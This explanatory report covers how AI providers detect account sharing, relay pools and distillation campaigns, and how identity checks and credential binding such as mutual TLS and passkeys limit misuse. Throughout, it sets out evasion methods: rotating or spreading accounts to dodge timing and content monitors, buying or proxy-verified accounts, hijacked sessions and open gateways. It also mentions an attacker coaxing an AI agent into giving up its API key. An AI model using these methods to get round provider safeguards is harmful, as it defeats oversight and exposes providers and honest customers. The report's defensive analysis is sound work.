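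One person rarely types in two conversations at once, so sessions that overlap day after day suggest that someone else has the login too. Messages sent from Singapore and Frankfurt an hour apart can show the same thing, because a single user would have had to travel about 10,000 kilometres in between. The requests may also look like the work of different people, for example when an account asks for help with chemistry homework in Korean, a lease in German and a cover letter in Portuguese in one afternoon.

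Honest customers produce all of these signs. People keep a chat open on a laptop and a phone, and an AI agent may be working for them at the same time. Travellers appear in two countries, and so can someone who stays at home if a VPN or an employer's network routes their traffic through another country. Translators and bilingual families switch between languages, and almost everyone uses an account for different kinds of task. An office network can also hide sharing, because it puts a hundred colleagues behind one address.

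Signs of sharing are more convincing when they divide the requests in the same way. If the Korean requests always come from one phone in the evening, the German ones come from a laptop, and the two overlap several times a week, two people are probably using the account. Different names and employers in the two sets of conversations would strengthen the case, though the provider would have to read the conversations to find them.

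These signs are weak evidence of sharing on an API account, because a firm that builds a product on a model may have thousands of people behind one key. They are more useful for personal subscriptions and for programmes with a list of approved users, where the provider knows how many people to expect. A security firm with 75 approved users of a gated model may well have sessions in five countries, but no one user should regularly be typing in two countries at once.

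Streaming services have had this problem for longer. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) describes a statistical test that uses only an account's film ratings to detect whether several people share it. One person's ratings tend to follow one set of tastes, while a couple's may fit better as a mixture of two. The researchers could also estimate how many people shared an account and work out who had rated what. A provider could try something similar with the subjects of requests, but these don't repeatedly measure one kind of taste as film ratings do. Someone who plans a holiday and fixes a spreadsheet on the same day could be mistaken for two people.

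People sometimes share streaming accounts with acquaintances or strangers. In *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of shared streaming accounts, more than half of the responses described splitting the cost, usually with people found through acquaintances or online communities. Thirteen participants were strangers to the account's owner. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) found the same habits among people who share chatbot accounts. One participant used Gamsgo, a website where people form groups to split a subscription, and another thought strangers might be better to share with than friends. Strangers who meet on a website are more likely to log in from places far apart than a couple in one flat, who are much harder to detect but also matter less to the provider.

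Relays remove the geographic signs of sharing. In the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, several users can use one account without receiving its login, because the operator's software sends every request. The provider can then recognise the sharing only from the mix of work on the account.

Anthropic found one such account while investigating biological research. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The operator had opened the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and connected through anonymizing servers in the United States. Part of the evidence came from other accounts, because Anthropic traced the logins to proxies that a banned account farm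 had also used.

### Links between accounts

An investigator can draw such evidence as a graph. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share something, such as a payment card, a network address, a prompt template or a pattern of activity. A group of accounts with many edges between them may be a pool.

In online courses, some students collected correct answers with one account and submitted them from another. *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (2015) grouped accounts from 115 courses. It merged all accounts with the same usual network address, then merged all groups that contained the same username, and repeated both steps until nothing changed. Two accounts could end up in the same group without sharing a usual address if a chain of other accounts connected them. The study used this grouping only to narrow down pairs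 of accounts that had already passed other filters.

That caution matters because a common feature creates a huge number of edges. If 2,000 people use one university network, they form about two million pairs, nearly all innocent. Three accounts with the same card number form only three pairs, and each deserves attention. The investigator therefore gives more weight to a match on a rare feature.

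Rarity alone is not enough when there are many accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Suppose that two unrelated accounts have a one-in-100,000 chance of matching on some payment detail, one in 10,000 of matching on timing, and one in 1,000 of using the same prompt template. If the three kinds of match are independent, their probabilities multiply:

| What a pair must share | Chance for an unrelated pair | Pairs expected by chance |
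|---|---|---|
| Payment detail | 1 in 100,000 | 5 million |
| Payment detail and timing | 1 in 1 billion | 500 |
| Payment detail, timing and template | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.5 |

The provider can weight each edge by the number of zeros in its rarity, here 5, 4 and 3. (Formally, the weight is the base-10 logarithm of one over the probability.) The weights of independent matches add up, so the three together score 12. A pair needs about 11.7 before the provider should expect fewer than one false pair among the 500 billion.

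The method from the online courses would fail badly if it used the payment detail alone. Five million edges give each account an average of ten. If the edges were random, merging all connected accounts would put more than 99.9% of accounts into a single group.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay for ten of the million accounts. Colleagues may well share a card, working hours and a template, so these firms alone contribute up to 45,000 pairs that match on all three. The matches correctly show that one organisation is behind the accounts, but whether it has done anything wrong depends on who it is and what it agreed to.

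### Timing and content as evidence

Operators can hide payment details and addresses more easily than they can hide how their software distributes work. Khilar (2026) tried to link accounts using only the times when requests arrived and answers finished, in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*.

Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next request from another account, so about eight accounts are busy at any moment. If 40 unrelated people each used the model a fifth of the time, eight would also be busy on average, but the number would mostly wander between about five and eleven. Khilar measures this difference with an occupancy ratio:

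R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the individual accounts' variances

Each of the 40 unrelated accounts has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These variances add up to 6.4, which is also the variance of the total, so R is 1. If the eight programs never pause, the total never changes and R is 0. Accounts that take turns therefore have an R below 1, whatever their users ask.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the pool's accounts. Given 20% of them, Khilar ranked the remaining suspects within 20 minutes. The tests included between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts from Chutes, a service that runs AI models. In every test, a randomly chosen member of the pool ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time. At 92%, with 3,000 outsiders, about 240 of them would rank above a typical member. Investigators can use the ranking to decide which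 accounts to examine next, but a provider that banned every account near the top would ban many honest customers.

The Chutes records also contained two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent almost the same number of requests. Khilar's software classified both as relays that used their accounts in strict rotation. But when it had no known accounts to start from, it failed to find other rotating pools that Khilar had planted in the data. It also can't tell a relay from a legitimate company that spreads one queue of jobs over several keys.

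An operator can avoid these patterns by assigning each program its own account. Under generous quotas, this does not reduce the pool's output. When quotas were tight and the operator could run few programs at once, assigning accounts this way cut output to between 55% and 61% of what it would otherwise have been. Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a rotating pool. The provider can also test for sharing by delaying the end of some answers on one account by a fraction of a second. If requests from another account then start late too, the same program is probably using both.

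Providers can also link accounts by the content of their requests. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted groups of 50 accounts among real chatbot users. Each group ran a campaign to collect training data for another model, but no account sent more than a typical user. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose requests covered unusually similar subjects caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When it raised an alarm, nearly every account it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Those are enough to start a search for the others by timing or payment details.

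Those results came from small populations in which the planted accounts made up at least 14%. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both worked and kept false alarms low. An honest customer who tested a model on a set of school maths problems from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. A relay that forwards real users' questions may be invisible to any monitor of this kind, because its traffic consists of what ordinary users ask.

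### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's reports on illicit distillation describe the largest known account pools. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

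The signs of common control were the kinds of links that form edges in the graph. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Across the campaigns, variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. One such prompt on its own, such as a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, would have looked harmless.

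In a June letter to US senators seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the alleged campaign involved about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

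By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, having added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. It now attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. If both counts are right, the campaign grew after the letter and averaged more than two million exchanges a day in the last eight weeks. That fits the peak of nearly three million a day that Anthropic reports, but the count may also have risen because investigators traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

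Anthropic attributed another 23 million exchanges over the same three months to Moonshot. According to Anthropic, some of these exchanges were requests from users of Moonshot's own Kimi models. Moonshot passed the requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users, and accounted for 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July.

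Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. One contained nearly 5,000 accounts that used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which removed many of the obvious links between them. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other pool. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linked accounts may share a relay even if their requests come from different companies.

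Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a pool and act against the whole pool, instead of banning each account as it appears. But at Alibaba's scale, every extra day of investigation could let the pool obtain millions more answers.

SenseTime's case shows a limit of linking accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, so it needed no account pool of its own. MiniMax instead set up a relay through a shell company, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The relay's customers could have been sending ordinary requests, and the harm came from what MiniMax allegedly did with the answers.

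Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. A pool of fake customers can get around a country ban, but it doesn't help much in gaining access to a model that requires individual approval.

### Why a limit on each account fails

Dividing the reported volumes by the number of accounts shows how little each one had to do:

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
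|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Alibaba, peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |

Almost any regular user sends more than six requests a day, so a limit strict enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would make the service useless to paying customers. Alibaba's peak looks more suspicious, but a programmer with a busy AI agent could also reach 860. These figures are averages. Some accounts in each pool may have been much busier than others, but Anthropic does not publish the spread.

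An operator can also get around a limit easily by using more accounts, which raises its costs but doesn't stop the campaign. If the provider had allowed each account only 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to match its peak day. That is more than it used that day, but not much more than the pools of 20,000 to 25,000 that Anthropic has already seen.

Older detection methods have the same weakness. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that two well-known ones, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an attacker's account contains the complete attack and an honest account contains none of it. Spreading the attack over thousands of accounts and mixing it with ordinary requests breaks both assumptions. The paper's own detector instead tests a window of traffic that may come from many users.

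Limits can still help with detection, because an operator who reaches them has to rotate among accounts, and rotation leaves the timing patterns that Khilar measured. But this works only if the accounts are busy. At fewer than six requests a day, a typical account in Moonshot's pool would have sent nothing in a 20-minute window. The pool's requests also came from real Kimi users, so their topics would have revealed little. For a pool like that, the provider relies mostly on evidence of how the operator opened, paid for and connected to the accounts.

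Classifiers, programs that recognise suspicious requests, can quickly catch the more obvious distillation accounts. Khilar quotes Anthropic's figures from October, which say that the classifiers ban tens of thousands of these accounts, often within two hours of an account joining a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is measured per account, up to 1,000 of every million honest customers could still be wrongly banned.

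### How far to trust the attribution

Among the accused companies, Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and DeepSeek did not answer a request that Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). China's commerce ministry had just called similar accusations by US security agencies groundless. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China insisted in July that its AI industry had made its progress independently.

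Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not responded by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic named SenseTime as well three months later.

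Tian is right about the technique. Companies routinely use distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's answers. Jacob Klein, who leads threat research at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that Anthropic does it too, and objected only to doing it without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group takes the same position in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google sells distillation as a service, but its terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission. The report describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts and attributes such attempts to companies and researchers all over the world, whereas Anthropic listed Chinese firms.

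The dispute is therefore about permission and false identities, and about whether Anthropic has named the right companies. As evidence, Anthropic cites network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For example, metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic holds the records.

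Anthropic also has reasons to make the accusations. It competes with these companies, sells the product they allegedly took, and argues in the February report that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. It sent its June letter to members of the Senate banking committee.

Some of Anthropic's claims require more trust than others. Anthropic can see cards and prompts, so it is well placed to know that thousands of accounts shared them. To name the company behind a relay, it has to interpret clues that the relay may have mixed with other customers' traffic. How much the answers improved a particular model is even harder for Anthropic to know, because that depends on work inside the accused company. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the US government's claim about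 that model. This source may also have an interest, since Shen writes for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba bought in 2016.

### Pools that anyone can download

Running a small account pool no longer takes much skill. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI chat services into an API for other programs. Developers created 93% of them in 2026, about half of them between August and October. The projects drew on 64 AI services, most often the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

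The researchers traced 1,588 routes through the code, from a user's request to an AI service and back. On 304 of them (19.1%), the software could choose or rotate among several accounts. One project uses the first account on its list that still has free allowance left, then switches to the next when that runs out. A provider might notice that one account regularly stops sending requests just as another starts. Another project chooses an account at random for each request, which leaves a less obvious trace.

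Some projects need no account. Aurora, for instance, uses the anonymous version of ChatGPT and invents a new identity when required. The provider then has no payment details or registration to link, so it has to rely on IP addresses and the behaviour of the software.

Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 57 restricted automated access and 35 restricted the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims to free allowances. The study examined what the code can do but did not measure how many people use it or how many accounts they have. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the most popular had 75,841.

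That popularity makes it risky to link accounts by their software. Thousands of strangers may run the same project, so their requests will have the same format and perhaps the same unusual errors. Projects also copy from one another, and the researchers found 1,828 identical code changes that appeared in more than one project. A match in request format is therefore weak evidence of a link unless something else connects the accounts.

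### What relays deliver

Relays that substitute other models also affect what a provider can see. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) presents the first systematic comparison of relays with official services. Customers used relays because of the official services' high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. A detailed examination of three relays found widespread differences in behaviour from the official services, and signs that some endpoints were not using the advertised model.

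*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test for such substitutions. The researchers ask a model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions it always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. In one set of tests, the genuine model repeated its earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. The test flags a relay if its answers differ from the official model's earlier answers more often than the official model's own new answers do.

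Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven. They set the test to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, so chance should account for only one or two of the flags. A flag alone doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, which makes it practical to repeat.

Repeating the test is worthwhile because relays change. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. Five of their 20 relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. At one, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. Four relays returned requests to use software tools that the customer had explicitly switched off, though none did so in the second round.

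A relay's advertised sales are therefore a poor guide to how much unauthorized traffic reaches a provider's models. Some customers who think they are using Claude or GPT may never appear in the provider's records. The same tests could let an outsider check the accusation against Moonshot, by running a Kimi model whose weights are public and comparing its answers with those of Moonshot's hosted version. The test would work only while Moonshot was passing requests on, and only for a user whose requests it selected.

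A provider could also become a relay's customer, send requests containing an unusual phrase, and search its own records for the phrase to find the accounts the relay used. If the relay picked at random from 5,000 accounts, about 1,100 such requests should reveal a fifth of them, the share Khilar started from when expanding pools by timing. The provider would need about twice as many requests if the relay sent half of them to a cheaper model instead. If the relay kept each customer on the same few accounts, the provider would find only those few and would have to sign up under many different customer identities to find the rest.

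## Can a provider make sure that the user is the one it approved?

Tracing a relay's accounts takes time, and the relay keeps working until the provider bans them. It would be better to prevent the operator from opening the accounts at all, and to prevent a thief from using an honest customer's credential. Providers have a separate control for each problem, though people often confuse the two controls. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is as a condition of access. Credential binding ties a credential to a particular machine or person, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. A provider that only checks identity knows who opened an account, but not who is using it now.

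### Who has to show identification

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly ask for identification when a customer wants something restricted or has done something suspicious. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the checks OpenAI may require before a customer can use certain models, features or programmes. A business gives its legal name, address and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. An individual photographs a physical government ID and may have to add a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more.

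A customer who fails keeps whatever access they already had. OpenAI also sometimes asks existing users for ID to confirm that they may use its services at all, and makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

Access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models goes through a separate programme, Daybreak Access, so passing this check does not grant it. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, and to buy a paid plan and set up a physical security key before they can start the identity check. Organisations apply separately. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks them for identification and the professional purpose of their work, and says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

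OpenAI's contract gives approved customers a financial reason to guard their credentials. If someone uses an approved credential in breach of the programme's terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover those damages, without the usual limits on liability. Some government bodies are exempt.

Anthropic asks for much the same documents. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that a company called Persona collects and holds the images. Okta, which sells login software, reports in *Free tokens for sale* that Anthropic began using Persona for some new accounts in April 2026.

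Anthropic may require the check when a customer wants certain capabilities or during routine account reviews. It can also do so after signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but discounts and free credits are a likely reason, since they make a fake student or startup account cheaper to run than an ordinary one.

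Google's check on ordinary cloud customers concerns payment. Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* describes rare cases in which Google notices suspicious billing activity and asks for a photo ID and either the card or a bank statement. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google accepts scans. It also leaves the account running during the check, so a fraudster who never sends the documents may still get a few more days of use.

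Google vets the organisations that use its restricted cybersecurity model, but depends on them to know which individuals are using it. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced the Fairwind Program in September with more than 650 partners, including government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and may not share or resell it. They must also make each user log in individually and track what employees do with the model.

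### How people get past the checks

The simplest way past an identity check is to buy an account someone else opened. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that websites openly selling fraudulent accounts have kept growing since late 2024. It attributes much of the problem to email providers, because a fake email address is enough to start opening accounts elsewhere, including on AI platforms.

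An identity check makes such accounts harder to produce, but a seller can pay real people to pass it. devtake's *Chinese grey market Claude API stolen credentials*, an article on a small website that retells other outlets' reporting, describes relay operators recruiting people abroad to pass Anthropic's live check and mentions a sum of $30. The article is weak evidence of the price, but the method is plausible. Better tests for forged documents would not help, because the document is genuine, the face matches it, and the person hands over the account afterwards.

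Company records have a similar weakness. A provider can use an official register to confirm that a shell company like the one behind MiniMax's alleged relay exists, but the register may not show who controls it.

GTG-50020, the criminal group that wanted an unreleased Claude model, used lookalike pages to capture the sessions of people who had just passed a real identity check, so it didn't need willing helpers. It used the sessions from its own computers and kept copies of the documents. Anthropic doesn't name the services involved, so the case shows that the method works but not that anyone has used it against an AI provider. The group was running a phishing operation, not reselling models.

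The same group also opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. Its software disguised the browser, used home internet connections, solved CAPTCHAs through a paid service, read the confirmation emails and completed identity-verification steps. The group then stored the verified accounts for later operations. A provider that checks customers only at sign-up would have no reason to look at such an account again until someone started misusing it.

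Banning an operator's accounts doesn't stop the operator from coming back under another name. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

An identity check can even mislead the provider when a key has been stolen. Suppose a thief uses a dentist's key, and the provider notices odd traffic and asks for identification. The dentist shows a passport and passes. If the provider then closes the case, the thief can keep using an account that now looks more trustworthy than before. The provider has to replace the key as well, because the passport shows only that the dentist is a real customer.

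### What an account has to earn

Even a check that people can beat may be worth having if beating it is expensive. For a relay operator, an account is a supply that runs out:

profit = daily value × days before a ban − cost of the account

Suppose an account brings in $20 a day, lasts ten days and costs $15 to set up. The operator makes $185. If an identity check raises the cost to $150, the profit falls to $50. If the provider also bans the account after five days instead of ten, the operator loses $50. (All of these figures are invented.)

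| Cost of the account | Profit if banned after 10 days | Profit if banned after 5 days | Time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $185 | $85 | 18 hours |
| $150 | $50 | −$50 | 7.5 days |

Neither measure alone makes the account unprofitable, but together they do. The last column shows how much time the check gives the provider. To make the operator lose money, the provider has to ban a $15 account within 18 hours, which leaves little time to make sure it isn't banning an honest customer, but it has a week to ban a $150 account.

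Some accounts are banned too quickly for the check to matter. Anthropic's classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours of their joining a campaign. At $20 a day, an account earns less than $2 in that time, so the operator loses money even on the $15 version. The check matters more for a relay whose traffic resembles ordinary users' traffic, because the provider may need weeks to recognise it.

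The $150 cost applies only if the operator needs a new person for every account. If one person could verify ten accounts, the extra $135 would come to $13.50 each, and an account banned after five days would again make a profit, of $71.50. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person therefore matters about as much as the check itself. The limit doesn't stop the same person from verifying accounts at Anthropic and Google too. And if someone will really verify an account for only $30, the account costs $45 in total, and the operator still makes $55 in five days.

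The daily value may also be higher than the access fees suggest. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, several Chinese developers describe the fee as a way to attract customers, and selling the customers' recorded exchanges as the real business. If those records brought in another $10 a day, the account that lost $50 would break even. A provider can lower the daily value by giving new accounts a small quota, though this would also limit honest new users.

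Raising the cost of accounts works best against small resellers. One of the two pools that Alibaba allegedly used had nearly 5,000 accounts. Raising the cost of each from $15 to $150 would have added about $675,000, which could ruin a reseller but is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The calculation also hardly applies to people who want a gated model for their own use, such as the group that built websites with Mythos Preview and made no money from it.

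### Tying the credential to a machine or person

Google's *API Key Management and Security* warns that anyone with an active API key can use Google's services without any further check. Partly for this reason, Google has been replacing the keys for Gemini. According to Google, an old key identified only a project to bill, while a new key gives its holder the permissions of a particular service account, which the customer can limit. The Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted old keys on 19 June 2026, according to DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, and Google set September as the date to reject the rest.

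The new keys identify the account but not the person or machine using it. A thief who copies one can act as that service account until Google detects the leak, which Google expects to do quickly. Requests made with these keys also don't appear in the usage metrics for service accounts, so anyone watching those metrics for misuse would miss them.

Short-lived credentials limit how long someone can use a copy. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program can obtain one. An administrator first writes a rule linking the program's identity on a platform such as AWS to a service account at Anthropic. To get access, the program presents a signed token from that platform. Anthropic checks the signature and the rule, then returns its own short-lived token with the service account's permissions. Each program has its own roles and activity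 record, whereas several programs might previously have shared a key. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar arrangement.

A short-lived token that someone publishes by mistake soon expires, which protects against most leaks in public code. Short lifetimes help less against a thief who is ready to use a token immediately. If tokens last an hour, a thief who copies one at a random moment has half an hour on average to use it, which is enough time for a flood of requests like the one in CrowdStrike's case.

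Anthropic offers a method, based on Apple's App Attest, that issues short-lived tokens to genuine copies of a customer's registered iPhone app. Developers would then not need to put a readable API key in the app, as dozens of those in Gao and colleagues' study had done. But the method proves only that the app is genuine. Anyone can install the app, so the developer still has to limit what each user can do.

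A customer can also limit access to requests from its own network addresses. OpenAI recommends this for software that runs on fixed servers, to reduce the damage from a leaked key. The list of allowed addresses can contain up to 50 addresses or ranges, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*. One common size of range covers 65,536 addresses. A firm that lists such a range because its cloud servers keep changing address may also be allowing requests from thousands of strangers who rent servers from the same cloud company.

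OpenAI's list of allowed addresses for API requests doesn't apply to people logging in to its developer website, so a thief who logs in there as an owner of the organisation could add an address to the list. For ChatGPT workspaces at companies and universities, OpenAI has a separate list that blocks users at other addresses even if they have valid credentials.

People can protect their logins with a physical security key, a small device that signs a challenge from the website. The browser includes the address of the site the user is actually on in what the device signs, so a signature captured by a lookalike page won't work on the genuine site. A passport or selfie isn't tied to a website's address, which is why GTG-50020 could pass victims' documents through its own page.

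Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that individual Daybreak members had until 1 September to set up a device with a hardware-backed passkey. OpenAI later extended the deadline to 1 October for existing members. The passkey's secret must stay inside the device, and a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. When a member registers a device, OpenAI asks for signed proof of the device's model.

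Permissions for each model limit the harm from a leaked credential. In an organisation approved for Daybreak, an owner has to switch the programme on for a particular project. The person who runs the project can't do this, and the organisation's default project isn't eligible. Someone who stole the key to such a firm's customer-service chatbot would reach only the models allowed in the chatbot's project. This makes it much less likely that someone testing stolen keys will find a restricted model by chance.

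### One request, step by step

The strongest protection for programs is to make them prove that they hold a secret without sending it. Mutual TLS is one way to do this. In ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects most websites, only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the customer's program does too.

Suppose a security firm uses a model from its own server. The server creates two linked keys, a private one that stays in a protected chip and a public one that anyone may see. The firm runs a certificate authority, a system that vouches for its machines, and this issues a certificate for the server's public key. An administrator then tells OpenAI to trust that authority and turns on the requirement for the firm's project. From then on, a request goes like this:

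1. The firm's program connects to OpenAI's endpoint, which presents its own certificate and asks for the program's.
2. The program sends its certificate. The chip uses the private key to sign a summary of the messages so far, which include random numbers created for this connection. A signature copied from an earlier connection would not fit.
3. The endpoint uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature. It also checks that the firm's authority issued the certificate.
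4. The program sends its prompt and its usual API key or token over the same connection.
5. The service checks the key, the project's permission to use the model and, if the firm has set one, the list of allowed addresses.
6. The model runs, and the service charges the request to the project.

A thief who has only the API key fails at step 2. Copying the certificate doesn't help, because it contains only the public key.

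According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the certificate is required in addition to the API key. Someone with one of the firm's accepted certificates could presumably use it with a colleague's key from the same project. A stricter design puts a fingerprint of the program's public key into the token, so that, unlike an ordinary bearer token, it works only for the machine that holds the matching private key.

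DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession") is an internet standard that uses the stricter design without client certificates. For each request, the program signs a short statement containing the endpoint's address, the time and a number used only once. The service checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint in the token. Someone who intercepts both the token and a statement can at most try to repeat that request at that endpoint, and the service can reject a statement whose number it has already received.

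A firm can also use certificates to replace static keys. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* describes a test version of workload identity federation in which a program presents its certificate to obtain access, and OpenAI relies on the certificate authorities that the firm has already registered for mutual TLS.

An attacker who can change these arrangements may be able to bypass them. According to OpenAI, anyone with an Admin API key, which is used to manage an organisation, can change its certificates. If the firm requires certificates only for one project, a thief with the admin key could register their own certificate authority without presenting a certificate. Requiring certificates for the whole organisation prevents this, because the rule then covers admin requests too. OpenAI records every change in the organisation's audit log, so reviewing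 the log can reveal unauthorised changes.

### What still gets through

Malware on the approved machine can defeat every step in the list. It can use the chip to sign, just as the firm's program does, without stealing the private key, and send requests from the right address with the right certificate. Binding still limits the thief, who has to keep access to the machine and can't sell copies of the credential to relays. The thief loses access if the firm finds the malware and disconnects the machine.

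An attacker can get around a secure login by stealing the session of a user who has already logged in. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned some users in late summer about malware that copied their logged-in browser sessions. The attackers used these sessions to consume the owners' Claude allowance. Anthropic signed the affected users out and removed their saved cards. A hardware key would not have prevented this, because it protects the login and these users had already logged in. To stop this kind of theft, a provider would have to bind the session to the device as well, or ask for the hardware key again before any sensitive action.

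Gateways such as LiteLLM also weaken binding. If a company sends all its requests through a gateway, the gateway holds the certificate, and the provider receives the same valid proof whoever sent the request. An outsider who can reach a badly protected gateway can therefore send requests with valid proof without stealing anything. An AI agent can cause the same problem. METR's attacker asked an agent for its API key. If the key had been bound, the copy would have been useless, but the attacker might have been able to ask the agent to do the work instead.

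A willing insider is even harder to stop. An approved employee can log in, touch the security key and give a friend the keyboard, or set up a small relay on the approved server. The provider can't detect this from a signature, because the machine and the login are both approved. Individual logins at least record whose access was used, which gives the employee a reason not to share it. Narrow permissions limit what the friend can reach. They would have done more than binding against the contractor in the Mythos case, who had an approved place to work from.

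### What honest users pay

Much of the burden of identity checks falls on people without the right document. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital IDs and temporary paper ones, so someone waiting for a new driving licence may have nothing to show. OpenAI accepts documents only from certain countries and territories, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic lets people try several times and then ask its staff for help. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff can't overturn or explain a decision.

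Small developers can also fail verification because they don't fit a provider's categories. In *Being an Indian individual, how can i setup and verify billing*, a question on Google's developer forum, someone called goga describes being unable to verify a billing account. Google required a certificate of incorporation, a tax registration or similar papers, and goga had no company.

Even people with valid identity documents may have to wait for approval. A developer called Prepmind_AI posted *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)* on the day a project was due. Every Gemini request was failing with a message that the account had no credit left. A reply on the forum confirmed that prepaid credit doesn't work until the identity check is complete, and suggested three workarounds, including connecting the project to a billing account that had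 already passed the check. This is sensible advice for an honest developer, but a relay operator could do the same with a bought account.

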